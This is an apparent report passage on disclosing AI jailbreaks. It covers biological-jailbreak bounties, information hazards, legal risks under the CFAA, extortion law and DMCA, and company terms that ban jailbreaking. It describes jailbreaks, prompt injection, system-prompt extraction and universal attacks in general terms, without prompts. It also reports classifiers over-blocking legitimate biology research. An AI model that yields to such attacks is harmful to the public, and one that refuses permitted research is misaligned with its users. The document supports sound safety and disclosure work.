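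Existing bodies are more useful for ordinary software flaws than for jailbreaks. CERT/CC will take up a flaw that a vendor disputes, so it is a sensible place to report a neglected connector or a broken sandbox. But MITRE and Japan's IPA both turned Schwartzman away when he reported a ChatGPT data leak.

The advantage of telling officials privately instead of publishing is that attackers don't learn the technique. But officials can take steps that no vendor's security team would consider, and the reporter has no say in which ones they take. After Jassy's call, Anthropic's customers lost access to both models over a jailbreak that Anthropic later fixed with a new classifier. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but the models were already offline by then.

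A red-teamer can reduce this risk by approaching a technical office such as CAISI before any political one, and by asking it to reproduce the finding rather than have the product removed. The report should include the developer's reply, the results on weaker models and what the tester hasn't tried. The developer should receive the same report at the same time so that it can respond to the evidence directly. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, so a tester with a finding like Amazon's now has an obvious place to send it first.

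## Biological and chemical jailbreaks: when the proof is itself dangerous

A tester who takes over a coding agent can prove it harmlessly by opening the computer's calculator. But the complete proof that a chatbot will explain how to make a biological weapon is a correct, detailed answer, which is what an attacker wants. Every screenshot or saved file of that answer is another copy that somebody could steal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the risks of spreading true information "information hazards."

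The answers have also become more valuable to attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that the model could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

### Where the software analogy fails

A tester knows that a software exploit works when it opens the calculator, but a chatbot's answer about biology can read like expert advice and still be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes answers that were off by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while the rest carried them forward. A tester without the right training could therefore raise the alarm over a useless answer or fail to recognise a dangerous one. Specialists disagree too. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's,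 while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some attacks cut a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. So even if a tester shows that the model answered a forbidden question, the method might be of little use to an attacker.

A software flaw usually belongs to one product, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with success rates of up to 88%. If a tester publishes a shared weakness after one company fixes it, the other companies' models are still exposed.

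Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware. The developer of such an open-weight model can't fix or recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two critics, both students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published it to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them also drew on software security, pointing out that software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

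Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides of the debate over publication were relying on conclusions that hold for software but may not hold for AI. Whether publication makes people safer depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

They ask whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, and whether those attackers have the skill and resources to use it. Publication most helps people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Ready-made code widens the zone to include people with little skill.

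On the defenders' side, the questions are whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for them.

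Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A tester can still argue that secrecy is dangerous because attackers are likely to find the jailbreak themselves.

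They were writing about AI research in general and left out benefits of openness other than security, such as holding companies to account. That omission matters when a developer has dismissed a finding, because publicity may be the tester's only leverage. Their questions still work well for jailbreaks, and the answers differ sharply between three cases.

When a company repairs a jailbreak in a chatbot that runs on its own servers, the repair protects every user at once, and nobody has to install it as they would a Windows update. The tester can then describe the weakness in general terms at fairly low risk. Publishing the exact prompt is more dangerous, because it may work on a competitor's model or on the company's next one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, a sensible precaution if old weaknesses can return.

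If the company can't fix the jailbreak, publishing the prompt gives attackers a lasting tool and does little for defenders except put pressure on the company. But a chatbot's operator can nearly always do something, even if it has to block an entire subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August it reduced these diversions by about 85%, but it kept blocking professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Such blocks can also harm legitimate users. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer who calls a jailbreak unfixable may therefore mean that the fix would hurt too many legitimate users. The tester can challenge that judgement by privately showing the developer evidence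 of how dangerous the answers are.

An open-weight model is the hardest case because classifiers on the developer's servers don't protect a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, lists among its threats that someone could steal them and circulate a version without safeguards. Someone could do the same with an open-weight model without having to steal it. Publishing a jailbreak prompt could still help an unskilled attacker, though a skilled one may have little need for it.

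Reporting dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights or train a safer version. After release, a public demonstration can show attackers which model to download. But a private warning can still influence the developer's next release and help others prepare, such as companies that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests.

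### How the biological bounties work

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to attack their biological safeguards under rules meant to keep the results private. Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and the company also invites testers from a vetted list. Anthropic reviews applications too. At both companies, accepted testers sign a confidentiality agreement before they start.

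Anthropic then gives its testers eight harmful biological questions and free access to a monitored version of the model, which they may use only to try to get those questions answered. An automated grader assesses how informative the answers are. The reward rises with the quality of the answers and the number of questions the jailbreak works on.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its most advanced public model | GPT-5.6 and later models |
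| Task | Eight biological questions | A fixed biosafety challenge; five questions in the GPT-5.5 round |
| Highest reward | $45,000 in its February 2026 risk report; $35,000 on its programme page | $50,000 |
| What testers may publish | That the programme exists and that they took part | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings, under the GPT-5.5 rules |

This design solves several problems with proof. Testers don't have to invent dangerous questions, and the developer can't object afterwards that a question was harmless. A tester who knows no biology can take part because the grader judges the answers. Nobody has to email dangerous text, since the conversation is already on the developer's servers.

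The tester still sees the answers, which is one reason to vet testers. A developer could reduce this risk by hiding the answers and returning only a score. Testers would then find it harder to improve their methods, but a successful tester wouldn't obtain eight harmful answers.

Both companies care most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several prompts. Anthropic explains that making a biological weapon probably takes months, so an amateur would need help with dozens of questions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on a single step, in which case one good answer could be enough. Anthropic acknowledges it is uncertain about this. Both companies may pay smaller sums for partial success,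 which gives testers some reason to report narrow jailbreaks.

Passing a test with more questions is stronger evidence that a jailbreak works broadly. If a jailbreak worked on 70% of the questions an attacker might ask, and each success were independent, it would answer all of five questions 17% of the time and all of ten 3% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions, half as many as the GPT-5 round, so a jailbreak that worked on only some questions had a better chance of passing. Testers can also adjust a prompt until it works on the specific questions in the test. The developer can check for this by trying the prompt on questions the tester has never seen.

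### What the bounties have found

In Anthropic's earliest test of this kind, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get ten forbidden questions answered, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers*. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a challenge to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two combined several narrower methods.

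That May, Anthropic offered testers up to $25,000 to attack new safeguards before it released them. This is a particularly good time to look for jailbreaks because attackers can't yet use them on the public product. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also invites reports of biological jailbreaks that people come across on social media or public forums.

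A later version of the safeguards did better. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic presents this as 0.005 flaws per thousand attempts. That rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can reuse a single method that works. The hours spent and the testers' skill are better evidence of the safeguards' strength than the number of attempts.

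By February 2026 the continuing programme had averaged more than 100 active testers a month. Anthropic reported that it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks from the bounty and other outside testing, and that it knew of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly since May 2025. It also admitted that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

OpenAI has offered bounties for biological jailbreaks since its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) gives no results from the earlier rounds, so readers can't tell whether the company raised the reward because testers kept succeeding or because they kept failing.

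### Who decides what counts

A developer that runs its own bounty decides whether its own model failed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information according to Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion". A tester who disagrees with the decision can't show the model's answers to an outside biologist without the company's consent.

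In its dispute with Pliny the Liberator over Fable 5, Anthropic said that some of the outputs he had posted didn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to Kovacs. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging an attack on safeguards it had built. If the dispute had arisen in a confidential bounty program, the public wouldn't have known about it.

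The confidentiality rules also cover jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. This has a safety reason, since an old prompt may work on another model, but it can also prevent the tester from warning that model's developer. If a method works on both Claude and ChatGPT, a participant in Anthropic's programme needs Anthropic's permission before reporting it to OpenAI. In software security, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can warn every affected company at once. AI companies could get much of the same benefit by letting their testers report privately to other companies' programmes.

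The published rules also set no deadline for repairs. When Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak, it considers whether the jailbreak is already public. Like the company's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, this gives a frustrated tester a reason to publish, and publishing a biological jailbreak could be disastrous. The remedy in both cases is to schedule the repair as if the method had already leaked.

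Anthropic has voluntarily published some embarrassing facts. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that a group of contractors had used its models for eleven months without the biological filters, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people were involved, according to thezvi. The bounty couldn't have uncovered this mistake, because its participants test a model with the filters on. Even a perfect record in the bounty would show only that the filters work where Anthropic applies them.

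Developers have good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, because attackers could use them, but much less reason to hide when testers reported a jailbreak, which model it affects, how severe it is and whether it has been fixed. They could let testers publish those facts after an agreed period. News of an unfixed jailbreak might encourage others to search for it, but attackers already know that jailbreaks exist, and they would learn far less from these facts than from a prompt.

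### Proof without the dangerous answer

Testers can sometimes replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had small teams of biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Expert graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise gave evidence of the model's ability without producing an attack plan. But it involved only five biologists, and skill at defending crops may not carry over to making weapons. Anthropic has similar doubts about one of its automated biology tests, which it plans to retire because a high score may not mean a design would work.

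A dismissed red-teamer usually needs to show that a safeguard fails, which calls for a different stand-in for the dangerous proof. A tester could get Fable 5 to answer one of the harmless questions its classifier blocks as a safety margin, then privately give the developer the method to try on the dangerous questions. The developer could fairly reply that nothing dangerous had got through, as Anthropic said of Amazon's finding, but it would have less excuse for refusing to try the method on the dangerous questions itself.

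If the developer refuses, a government institute could run the test, much as CNAS proposed for jailbreaks in general. Such an institute can employ biologists and keep the answers secure. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August report that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. An institute would need several graders for each finding, since experts can disagree as widely as the three chemists did. It would also need the companies' permission to test their models intensively, and a way to accept reports from independent testers.

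Researchers can also publish how often an attack succeeds without publishing how it works. The public can learn from Cisco's figure of up to 88% that the safeguards are unreliable, and the figure puts some pressure on the companies. But it is easy to misread on its own because it is the highest rate, and it depends on which questions the researchers asked and whether they counted only correct instructions as a success or also a refusal followed by a vague hint.

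A published rate is more informative if it comes with the number of attempts, the dates, the model versions and a description of the graders. The researchers can ask an outside expert to check a sample in confidence and confirm the result. They also have to decide whether to name the weakest model. Naming it lets customers and regulators hold the developer to account, but it also shows attackers where to start. A reasonable compromise is to give each company its own result privately, publish the range, and add the names once the companies have had time to strengthen their safeguards. For an open-weight model, adding the name would have to wait for something other than a patch, because a patch won't strengthen the copies already downloaded.

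## What the law permits: computer misuse, copyright and new bills

Testers who join a bug bounty have the developer's permission to work within its rules. Those who break the rules, or never had permission, have only public law to protect them, and legislators wrote that law mainly to catch thieves and saboteurs. In the United States, the criminal risk is fairly low while testers build stronger proof of a flaw on their own machines and in their own accounts. The risk rises steeply once they reach other people's data, and demanding money can be a crime even if they found the flaw lawfully.

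### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, criminalises obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the intruder damaged anything. A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the intruder sought financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor might argue that hunting for a bounty counts as seeking financial gain.

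For years, some courts held that people exceeded authorised access if they used a permitted computer for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, though not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because people exceed authorised access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

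It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. This matters to AI testers, who usually have a valid account but also a contract that forbids attacks.

Sending a developer a written description involves no access. The CFAA also poses little risk to someone who builds a working exploit for Windows or a coding agent on their own computer, because they can authorise the access themselves. A tester who steals dummy data from their own account on the developer's servers may have broken the developer's terms, but they have obtained only information they put there.

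Using one's own account doesn't fully protect a tester, however, because a test can reach data that belongs to someone else. For example, a tester might get a chatbot to run a program that escapes its isolated workspace and copies the company's files from its server.

Taking strangers' data is much riskier, even if nothing technical protects it. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler discovered that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right ID number. They collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014, after he had spent about a year in prison, an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. Auernheimer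 and Spitler could have proved the flaw with two friends' iPads, without exposing anyone.

A tester can also lose permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. That ruling predates *Van Buren*, but a red-teamer who opens a new account after an explicit ban or a lawyer's letter still takes a bigger risk than one who violates the terms of service.

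### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Justice Department for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) links the change to *Van Buren*, although Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* notes that the department had long taken this position informally.

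Under the definition in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, a tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must also work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section advises against charges, prosecutors who still want to bring them must first inform the Deputy Attorney General, according to a reprint of the announcement in Legal News (2022).

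The department will also decline most cases against people who only went beyond what a contract allowed, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains. The exception is contracts that put particular files or user accounts off limits in all circumstances. A tester who breaks a company's rules by attacking their own account is therefore in a better position than one who enters somebody else's.

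The policy binds only federal prosecutors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* cautions researchers not to treat it as a concrete assurance. The Justice Department can also change the policy without congressional approval.

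The risk of a civil suit matters most for live demonstrations. A company can sue under the CFAA for the cost of investigating an intrusion, usually only if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. A careful tester can cause that much expense without damaging anything, because the company has to find out what they touched, as GitHub did after Homakov's intrusion.

The policy also leaves a gap for AI, because it protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A data leak through prompt injection easily fits that description, but a jailbreak that produces racist hiring advice may not. Still, a tester who gets that advice by typing into their own account has probably not broken into a system.

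The definition gives a tester no extra rights after a dismissal. A developer's decision to close a report may help explain why the tester thought another demonstration was necessary, but it doesn't authorise the tester to enter a system.

### When a threat to publish becomes extortion

The Justice Department's example of bad faith is looking for flaws in devices to extort their owners. Federal law makes it a crime to send a threat across state lines against someone's property or reputation with intent to extort money or anything else of value. The CFAA also covers extortion through threats to damage a computer or reveal data taken from one. A tester who makes such a demand can therefore commit a crime even if the flaw is real, they found it lawfully and they never publish it.

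A tester who writes, "I will publish on 1 March, whether or not you have released a fix," is practising ordinary coordinated disclosure, because the company can't pay for a different outcome. If the message is instead "Pay me $20,000 or I will publish on Friday", the tester is demanding money to stay silent.

A demand for action can be harder to classify. A tester who asks for a repair before the deadline gains little personally, and the main beneficiaries are users, so the request is very different from ordinary extortion. The tester's legal position is much worse if they threaten to publish unless the company pays a disputed bounty, lifts a ban or offers them a job. It is safer to take the publication date from a standing rule, such as CERT/CC's 45 days, and to discuss any reward separately through the bounty programme. The tester should never offer to delay publication in return for payment.

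Calling the payment a bounty doesn't make it lawful. In 2016 two men took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded a six-figure sum. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony.

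### The request for a copyright exemption

AI testers have also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so the section can apply to someone who breaks a program's protections even if they only want to study it. Ferguson withheld the details of the flaw in Intel's video encryption because of this law.

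Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. Security researchers won one in 2015, but HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that it wasn't clear whether this protected people who test AI for discrimination and other harmful output. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss requested an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection for security research) and a group of academics wanted it to cover other harmful output too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

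An association of app makers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed the exemption. They argued that it was too broad, and the disc bodies feared that it would cover any television or disc player with AI inside. They also argued that the supporters had not identified any technological measure they needed to circumvent. In their view, the AI companies' terms of use were what stopped the testers. A lawyer for the copyright owners told a hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

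The Office denied the request on 25 October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, but its reasons mostly favored red-teamers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, concluded that ordinary AI red-teaming probably doesn't violate section 1201. She examined the obstacles that testers had described, considering only AI services that run on a company's servers.

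| What the tester does | Likely breach of section 1201? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | No | The tester still supplies a valid login |
| Hacks the login system | Possibly | A login system does control access |
| Spaces out requests to avoid hitting a usage limit | No | This complies with the limit |
| Changes internet address to avoid a usage limit | No | The limit doesn't effectively control access to a work |
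| Uses a jailbreak prompt | No | The system processes it like any other prompt |
| Retrains a model in a way that weakens its safeguards | Unlikely | Harmless retraining can weaken them too |

Her reasoning on jailbreaks depends on the statute's definition of an effective access control as one that requires users to supply information, such as a password, or apply some process to get in. She argues that a chatbot's safeguards have no equivalent of a password, because an almost endless variety of prompts will pass them. A clever prompt may defeat the safeguards' purpose, but it doesn't disable them as a technological measure.

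The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the Office, agreed with most of this in its *Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Rulemaking Recommendations* (2024) but supported an exemption. It objected that a tester might use a jailbreak to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. NTIA considered this circumvention because the model's training is meant to keep that text secret. The argument is stronger for system prompts than for most jailbreaks, because the tester obtains existing text that copyright may protect, whereas a jailbroken chatbot usually writes something new. The Register still thought jailbreaking was unlikely to fall under section 1201.

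The two agencies also disagreed about whether the law was deterring research. NTIA accepted academics' statements that it was. The Register wanted concrete examples, and the supporters' best ones involved companies closing accounts. One team had left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main study of jailbreaks partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney banned a researcher who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too. Neither company appeared to have relied on section 1201, so an exemption would not have kept the accounts open.

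The Register added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. That concern is reasonable, but an explicit exemption would have given nervous testers and their universities firmer protection than an agency's opinion that the law probably doesn't apply. A court could disagree with that opinion, which the Register based on what she repeatedly called a thin record. She also stressed that she wasn't approving the use of new accounts to get around bans. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the clarification and reads it as also covering prompt injection, but testers still face risks under the CFAA.

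Copyright law also treats building an exploit differently from sharing it. Section 1201 bans distributing tools made for circumvention, and the Office's temporary exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, even though it accepted that computer code is a form of speech. The ban might cover publishing a program that breaks a login system, but it shouldn't cover publishing a prompt if the Register is right about jailbreaks.

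The next round of exemption reviews has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, but its overview doesn't list their subjects, so it is unclear whether any covers AI red-teaming. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. To do better than in 2024, AI testers would need to show that somebody abandoned a project because of section 1201, rather than because a company closed their account.

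### Defences for researchers in Portugal and Britain

In December 2025 Portugal amended its cybercrime law so that researchers who meet strict conditions are not punished for unlawful access. Their only aim must be to find flaws they didn't create and improve security by disclosing them. They may do only what is needed to find the flaw, and may not change data, disrupt a service, steal passwords or use phishing. They must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. They may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings, which leaves some doubt about whether the law protects freelancers who live on bounties.

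These conditions give more protection to a tester who finds a flaw than to one trying to convince a sceptical developer. Once a tester has found and reported the flaw, it is hard to argue that a second, more dramatic intrusion is necessary to find it. Homakov would also have broken the ban on changing data. But the duty to report to the cybersecurity centre helps a tester whose finding the owner dismisses, because a public body already knows about it.

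Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* contained no such defence. A person commits its basic offence by using a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing they have no authorisation, even if they do no damage and mean to report what they find. Parliament later added an offence of supplying a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. This offence could apply to a researcher who publishes a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, particularly if they wrote that criminals will probably use it.

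In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and share flaws within certain safeguards. Until such a defence becomes law, a British researcher who tests a system without its owner's permission has to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case isn't in the public interest.

### The EU code and proposals in Congress

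The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with AI testers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results.

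In return, the evaluators may not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat, whereas under American extortion law, prosecutors and courts decide whether it does. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, but it can delay longer if disclosure would materially increase a serious risk, as it might with a dangerous biological jailbreak.

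This is close to what a dismissed red-teamer needs, because the company can't block publication by calling the finding unimportant. But companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so someone who finds a flaw from an ordinary account may not qualify. The code also can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action. Meta refused to sign the code and made none of these promises.

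In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, so none yet protected testers. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have legal permission to test, but independent red-teamers would still need separate wording that protected uninvited research, including a second demonstration after the company had closed the first report.

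## Company terms, account bans and the safe harbor proposal

Until legislators protect uninvited testing, independent red-teamers depend largely on what each company's contract allows. Someone who has broken no law can still lose an account, and with it the only way to test a model that runs on the company's servers. Companies generally bind every customer to terms of service and use bounty rules to make exceptions for people who test within a stated scope.

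### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research. OpenAI can suspend anyone it decides has broken the terms, or whose use could harm the company, its users or anyone else. Customers can appeal only to OpenAI's support team. OpenAI imposed the same rule on business customers in a 2025 agreement, so a tester couldn't avoid it by paying for direct access to the models.

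Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans "jailbreaking or prompt injection" unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. Anthropic can slow, suspend or close an account if it suspects a breach, and a banned customer may not return through another account. The policy allows people to use Claude for security research on systems they own or within an authorised bounty. That exception covers someone who uses Claude to attack their own server, but not someone who jailbreaks Claude itself. Security and biology professionals can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

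Since May 2024, Google's general terms have treated jailbreaking and prompt injection as abuse unless they take place within its own testing programmes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that one of these programmes, the AI bounty, accepts only three of Google's four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere.

GitHub, which suspended Homakov in 2012 and then apologised for its unclear rules, offers testers more protection. It promises not to "pursue civil or criminal action" over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy, and not to report them to the police. It also gives testers a limited exemption from its site policies. If a finding affects another company, GitHub notifies the tester and gets that company's promise not to take legal action before passing on details of the report. Such a promise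 would be useful in a case like Hacktron's, where an attack on one company's product went through another company's server.

Bans like these affect AI testers more than they affected earlier hackers. An AI company can monitor every prompt that reaches its servers, whereas Microsoft can't watch someone attack Windows on their own laptop. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it used automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse. A tester strengthening an attack may send much the same prompts as a criminal, and could lose their account before anyone reads their report.

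### What the bounty rules allow after a rejection

Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with each bounty report, under rules dated May 2026. Testers may combine several flaws if they need to demonstrate impact, but may not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. They also may not reveal a flaw's existence to "a third party or to the public" until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can.

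Anthropic sets no date after which that permission becomes unnecessary, and the rules don't mention rejected reports. Read strictly, they would even stop a tester from taking a dismissed finding to CERT/CC, which handles such disputes. The tester could argue that once Anthropic has decided there is no vulnerability, there is nothing to keep secret. Project Zero reasons this way when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. Rehberger published his finding about Claude after Anthropic had closed the report, and Anthropic responded by reopening it, but the rules don't guarantee that response.

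OpenAI's position is less clear because its documents differ. In an older version of its bounty rules, OpenAI told testers to keep details confidential until its security team authorised release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. It also denied protection to anyone who used threats or "other tactics to elicit a response under duress". A strict reader might include publication deadlines among those tactics, though they are normal in software security.

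OpenAI's later policy on assigning CVEs (OpenAI, 2025) requests that testers not publicise a flaw while the company is "working on a fix". If OpenAI has rejected the report, it isn't working on a fix, so a tester could reasonably conclude that the request no longer applies. The tester would still be wise to ask OpenAI, since it might apply the stricter bounty wording instead.

According to the FLARE-AI comparison, Google's AI bounty also allows public disclosure, as do nine of the 12 systems overall. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content does not, so a jailbreaker whom OpenAI redirects there from the bounty loses a recognised route to publication as well as the chance of a reward. GitHub's promise covers good-faith mistakes, so it would probably still protect a tester who misjudged what was allowed when trying again after a rejection.

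### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Its 23 authors included computer scientists, lawyers and an artist, and many had run into these obstacles in their own research.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compares researcher access, bounties, legal protections and the handling of suspensions at seven developers, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected research into what a model would say or do. Meta and Anthropic protected some security research but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave customers any explanation when they enforced their rules, and the paper found an appeals process at only OpenAI,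 Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI extended its protection to some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, except in the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation over his study of copied images. Replacing lost subscriptions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans also covered credit cards and email addresses. The company warned in its terms that if a customer's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

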